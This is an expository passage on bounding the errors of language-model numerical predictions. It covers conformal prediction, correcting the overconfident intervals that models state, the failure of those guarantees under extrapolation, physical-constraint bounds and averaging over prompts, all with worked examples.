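The full-procedure data fit the law far worse, with an *R*² of about −26,000. This value mostly reflects that the voltage was too low, which the averages already showed. At 4.89 amperes, the generated voltage was 0.054, while the lowest voltage that the fitting limits allowed was 0.40.

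### Why a general limit on extrapolation doesn't follow

Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't generate valid data beyond a "Novelty Horizon". They define a task as beyond the horizon if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model didn't learn from its training text, or information from after its training. They also include in the definition that a model can't reliably perform such a task. Failure beyond the horizon is therefore partly true by definition, so the experiment would have to show that the three conditions predict failure.

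The study can't show this, because it covers only one circuit, with no familiar circuit for comparison. The researchers also argue that their circuit lies outside the convex hull, but they didn't measure whether it does. If the 2021 claim that high-dimensional prediction always falls outside the hull is right, this condition would rule out even tasks that models do well.

The results don't fit the proposed boundary. The paper places voltages below 0.3 volts inside the horizon, where ordinary Ohm's law applies and a model should do reasonably well. All the full-procedure data fall in this range, yet the researchers judge them badly wrong.

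The errors came from assumptions that GPT-5.2 made about an incompletely described circuit and wrote into a script, not from a model extending a numerical pattern too far. An engineer given only the basic prompt would also have had to guess, because it didn't mention the diodes. To test for a general limit, researchers would need many familiar and unfamiliar circuits, several scripts for each, and engineers working from the same descriptions as the model.

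## How can the error of a few-shot prediction be bounded?

A prediction can pass every physics check and still be far from the true value. To bound the error, a user needs either a record of the model's errors on similar cases or a constraint that rules out values far from the true one.

### From past errors to an interval

Conformal prediction turns past errors into intervals that contain the true value with a chosen frequency. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain its most common version, split conformal prediction, which works with any model, however inaccurate. For a few-shot prediction, the steps are:

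1. Fix the prompt, including its examples.
2. Set aside *n* measured cases that don't appear in the prompt. These are the calibration cases.
3. Have the model predict each calibration case, and record the size of each error.
4. Choose the coverage, 1 − α, which is the share of intervals that should contain the true value.
5. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error *q*.
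6. For a new case with prediction $\hat y$, report the interval from $\hat y-q$ to $\hat y+q$.

Suppose a model predicts the strengths of 19 steels with these errors, in MPa:

4, 9, 13, 18, 22, 27, 31, 36, 42, 47, 53, 60, 66, 75, 84, 96, 110, 135, 210

For 90% coverage, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 135 MPa. If the model predicts 1,480 MPa for a new steel, the interval runs from 1,345 to 1,615 MPa.

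The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19.

That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. With only 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance of drawing a set whose intervals cover less than 80% of new cases. The intervals may also cover nearly all ordinary steels but few unusual ones.

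Higher coverage requires more data. For 95%, the rank is 19, so the half-width is the largest error, 210 MPa. For 99%, the rank is 20, but there is no 20th error, so only an infinite interval is guaranteed to be wide enough. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) points out that the guarantee fails when α is below 1/(*n* + 1). A user therefore needs at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. A laboratory with five measurements could guarantee at most 83%, and only by using all five for calibration, which would leave no examples for the prompt.

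### Conformal prediction with in-context learning

Full conformal prediction uses all the examples for both prediction and calibration. For each of many candidate values of the unknown output, it adds the query and that value to the examples, refits the model and computes the error on every point. The candidate stays in the prediction interval unless its error is among the largest.

Refitting a model for every candidate can take a lot of computation. In *From predictions to confidence intervals*, Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) replaced the refitting with in-context learning, so a trained transformer only has to process the examples again with each candidate. They used a small transformer trained on noisy synthetic linear regression tasks and aimed for 90% coverage.

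Coverage approached 90% as the number of examples grew, whether the tasks had 15, 30 or 50 inputs. It closely matched the coverage of full conformal prediction with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. With 50 examples, the transformer took a median of 0.31 seconds and ridge regression 0.41. With 300 examples, the times were 0.38 and 0.42 seconds, and their ranges overlapped, so the transformer was only modestly faster.

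Coverage also held when the tasks had larger or smaller inputs and weights than those in training. The examples and the query still came from the same distribution as each other, and the conformal guarantee depends on that, not on the training data. Extrapolating beyond the training data may widen the intervals, but it doesn't by itself invalidate them.

The interval can miss the true value when the model extrapolates beyond the examples, because Huang and colleagues only tried candidates from a quarter of the outputs' range below the smallest output to a quarter above the largest. For the falling ball, the recorded distances run from 4.9 to 122.5 metres, so the largest candidate would be 122.5 + 0.25 × 117.6 = 151.9 metres. The interval could never contain the true distance at six seconds, which is 176.4 metres.

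The method also doesn't transfer directly to language models. The small transformer could attend to all the examples at once, but a language model processes them in order, which breaks the symmetry that full conformal prediction needs. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because the examples in the prompt stay fixed.

### Intervals from the language model

The simplest split conformal interval has the same width for every query. A user can get widths that vary with the query by asking the language model for a lower and upper limit, or by randomly sampling many answers to the same prompt and taking, say, their 5% and 95% quantiles.

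Sampling is slow because the model generates each number token by token. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to read the distribution from the model's internal state instead. They sampled 100 next values from Llama-2-7B for each of many number series, then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the quantiles of those samples from the model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt. Because the numbers varied widely in size, the probe predicted the order of magnitude separately from the scaled value.

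On synthetic series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real series, they contained 88.5% when the probe had trained on the same datasets, 82% when the datasets were new to it, and 68% when it had trained only on synthetic series. On synthetic data, a similar probe that estimated the mean predicted the true next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

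The coverage figures measure how well the probe reproduced the model's own distribution, which may be far from the true value. If Llama always answered between 140 and 144 metres for the falling ball, a perfect probe would predict that range, which excludes the correct answer of 176.4 metres.

Intervals that models state directly are usually much too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely raised coverage. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals covered 63% of answers, and its 99% intervals covered 64%. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude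 Opus 4.5, for population statistics. The models' 95% intervals covered between 9% and 44% of the true values, and more reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, use code to estimate causal effects from data. The models' 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Three quarters of the intervals that missed were centred near the true effect but were too narrow to include it. None of these three studies tested few-shot prediction, but they give good reason to check a model's stated interval before trusting it.

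Conformal prediction can correct such intervals. For each calibration case with stated limits *L* and *U* and true value *y*, Epstein and colleagues compute

$$s=\max(L-y,\;y-U)$$

This score is the distance by which the interval missed the true value, and it is negative if the interval contains that value. The user sorts the scores, takes the one at rank *k* as before, and moves both limits outwards by that amount. If the model states 1,450 to 1,510 MPa and the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 90, the corrected interval is 1,360 to 1,600 MPa. This correction brought coverage close to the intended level for all the calibrated models.

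Hobor and colleagues instead multiplied the stated interval widths by a factor learned from calibration cases, which usually brought coverage close to 95%. They flagged groups with fewer than 15 calibration cases as too small, but guaranteeing 95% coverage requires at least 19.

Calibration works less well when the spread of a model's answers has little to do with its errors. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained a small Qwen model to predict molecular properties and the speed or memory use of programs. In one version, they rewarded each answer for having a small squared error, which discourages variation between answers even where the true value is uncertain. After a standard rescaling of the spread, the coverage of this model's 90% intervals was off by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for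 ordinary fine-tuning.

Their own method scores *K* answers $p_1,\dots,p_K$ to the same question as a group:

$$R=-\frac1K\sum_{k}|p_k-y|+\frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k,\ell}|p_k-p_\ell|$$

The first term rewards closeness to the truth and the second rewards spread. Each answer's reward is the amount by which it raises the group's score. If the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, the 8 earns 0.36 and the 3 earns 0.11. The 8 earns more, even though it is further from the truth, because it is the only answer above 5. Training with this reward reduced the coverage error to 3 points. Conformal calibration could also have restored average coverage for the other versions, but their interval widths would still have been a poor guide to which predictions to trust.

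### When the query lies outside the calibration data

If all the calibration cases come from tests at 100 to 500 degrees and the new query is at 800, the cases are no longer exchangeable, because the new one is always the hottest. Its error may be larger than any in the record, and the ranking argument does not limit it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also warns that conformal intervals don't control how a model extrapolates outside the calibration data.

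In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 conventional methods, including conformal ones, on seven engineering datasets with a target of 95% coverage. When the test cases resembled the training cases, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. When the test cases went beyond the training data, such as older concrete or faster ships, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. The study didn't include language models, but the conformal guarantee fails for the same reason whatever model makes the predictions.

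In a smaller example, Balamurugan and Bush (2026, *OmniPilot*) predicted how many tokens per second a computing cluster would process. Their 80% intervals had about the right coverage within the measured range but missed all five test cases outside it. In one case, the interval was 8,669 to 17,815 and the measured speed was 24,167. If the true coverage had still been 80% and the cases were independent, the chance of missing all five would have been about 1 in 3,000. A simple check of whether each input lay inside the measured range flagged all five.

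Reweighting can help when the new cases come from a different mix of inputs but still overlap with the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each case a weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

where the two densities describe how common input *x* is among new cases and among calibration cases. The method then uses a weighted ranking of the errors. It treats the query's own unknown error as infinite, since nothing limits its size. If all 19 calibration cases and the query have weight 1, the query has 1/20, or 5%, of the total weight. The known errors have the other 95%, which is enough for a 90% interval. If the query has weight 3, its share is 3/22, or 14%, and no finite interval reaches 90%.

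Where there are no calibration cases, $p_{\text{cal}}(x)$ is zero and the weight is infinite. No weighting of errors from 100 to 500 degrees can reveal the error at 800 degrees. For this reason, the weighted method in Lawal and colleagues' study returned an infinite interval for 98% of the test points on the extrapolation datasets. Reweighting also assumes that the relation between input and output stays the same. If a formula is fitted to the first seconds of a ball's motion and the ball later reaches speeds where drag matters, the formula fails and reweighting can't correct for it.

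One solution, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends, is to choose calibration cases that lie along the axis of extrapolation. Suppose a laboratory has measured 19 alloys at 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 degrees. It can put each alloy's first five values in a prompt, have the model predict the sixth, and record the 19 errors. If a twentieth alloy is exchangeable with these but has been measured only up to 500 degrees, the errors give a valid interval for its value at 600. Each query lies beyond the examples in its prompt, but every task is to predict the 600-degree value from the five lower ones. The guarantee would not extend to 700 degrees or to a new kind of alloy.

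### Fixing the prompt before calibration

The errors used for calibration must come from the same prompt and settings as the new prediction. In one experiment by Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, renaming the variables probably raised GPT-4o-mini's error by 82%. An interval calibrated with the old names could therefore be far too narrow for predictions made with the new ones.

Changes in how the model runs have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested four small models on multiple-choice questions, where conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of an interval. The target was 70% coverage for compressed versions of the models at a temperature of 0.5. Coverage was within 1.5 points of the target when the calibration used the same settings, but 15 to 22 points too low on average, depending on the model, when it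 used different ones.

Using the calibration data to choose the best prompt also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose ten prompts are equally accurate and their errors are independent. A user calculates a 90% interval for each from the same 19 cases and keeps the prompt with the narrowest one. That interval is probably narrowest because the prompt's calibration errors happened to be small. On average, the chosen prompt's intervals would cover only about 78% of new cases. Real prompts share many of their errors, so coverage would usually fall by less.

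The simplest solution is to choose the prompt on one set of cases and calibrate it on another. With at least 99 calibration cases, the user can instead calibrate each of the ten prompts at 99% coverage. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses is then at most 10 × 1% = 10%, so whichever prompt the user chooses has at least 90% coverage.

### What known constraints add

A user can cut an interval to the physically possible range without losing coverage. If the falling ball's interval at six seconds is 150 to 190 metres, the limit for a fall in a vacuum reduces it to 150 to 176.4 metres. If the constraint holds, any true value in the original interval is also in the shorter one. If nothing remains after the cut, either the original interval did not contain the true value or the constraint is wrong.

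Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, prove a version of this for models that rate texts in whole numbers. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one permitted rating, 3, so they can shrink the interval to that rating without losing coverage.

Some constraints can bound the truth outside the data without any calibration cases. If a quantity *f* can't change faster than *L* per unit of *x*, then for every measured point $(x_i,y_i)$,

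$$|f(x)-y_i|\le L\,|x-x_i|$$

Each measurement gives an interval for *f*(*x*), and the true value must lie in all of these intervals. Their overlap widens with distance from the data, but unlike Liu and Chu's first-order bound, it involves no approximation. It describes the consistent set for a family of functions defined by a maximum slope instead of a formula.

Suppose the falling ball can't exceed 60 metres per second. Its last measured distance is 122.5 metres at five seconds. At six seconds it must be within 60 metres of that, and at ten seconds within 300. Other physical facts about a ball dropped in still air narrow the range further:

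| Constraints used | Distance at 6 s (m) | Distance at 10 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is at most 60 m/s | 62.5 to 182.5 | −177.5 to 422.5 |
| The ball also never rises | 122.5 to 182.5 | 122.5 to 422.5 |
| It also never slows down | 166.6 to 182.5 | 343.0 to 422.5 |
| It also never falls further than in a vacuum | 166.6 to 176.4 | 343.0 to 422.5 |

The third row uses the ball's fall of 44.1 metres in the fifth second, since it must fall at least that far in every later second. If a language model predicts 170 metres at six seconds, its error is at most 6.4 metres, the distance from the prediction to the farther end of the interval. This bound comes from five measurements and known physics, so it holds however the model arrived at 170.

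The slope limit *L* has to come from knowledge of the system, not from the examples. The ball's highest average speed between measurements was 44.1 metres per second. Using that as *L* would give an upper limit of 166.6 metres for the distance at six seconds, almost ten metres below the true distance in a vacuum. A slope limit can also fail when the system changes regime, as when an alloy's strength changes slowly with temperature for hundreds of degrees and then drops abruptly when the alloy melts. If the measurements contain errors of up to δ, the user must widen the interval by δ on each side.

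### Bounding the rate of violations

Someone who plans to use a prompt thousands of times may also want to know how often its predictions will be physically impossible. If each prediction has a probability *p* of violating a constraint, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

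If no violations occur, the upper limit on the violation rate is 9.5% after 30 trials, 0.99% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A single violation in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Even a rate just below 1% could mean nearly ten impossible answers per 1,000 predictions.

This calculation makes no assumptions about how the model works, but the test prompts must come from the same source as the prompts in later use, so 300 passes on queries within the range of the examples provide no limit for queries beyond it. The trials must also be independent. If a user tests 30 queries with ten wordings each, and the wordings of a query always pass or fail together, there are effectively only 30 trials and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

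### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over wordings doesn't remove an error that they all share. Suppose each prediction is off by a shared bias *b* plus an independent random amount with variance σ². The average of *M* predictions then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

In the earlier falling-ball example, the bias was 2.4 metres and the variance was 29.7, so a single prediction would have a typical (root mean square) error of 6.0 metres. Averaging the predictions from 12 different prompts would reduce this to 2.9 metres, but even 1,000 prompts would leave an error of 2.4 metres.

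Agreement between prompts is therefore not evidence of accuracy. An interval based only on the spread of the average narrows with every added prompt, even if it is centred on the wrong value. Shared bias can be large and extend across models. On questions about the health of Americans, the median estimate from Hobor and colleagues' models was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. More wordings of the same questions would probably not have closed that gap.

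The error of an averaged prediction can't exceed the average size of the individual errors, and averaging removes the need to choose the best prompt. A user can fix ten prompts in advance, average their predictions for each calibration case, and apply split conformal prediction to the errors of those averages. Any bias the prompts share then appears in the calibration errors and widens the interval.

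An average of physically possible predictions can itself be impossible. Suppose the prediction from one prompt has a 1 kg ball at rest at a height of 20.4 metres, and the prediction from another has it at ground level with a speed of 20 metres per second. Both states have 200 joules of energy. The average state, with a height of 10.2 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, has only 150 joules, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. The averaged prediction therefore needs checking as well as the individual ones.
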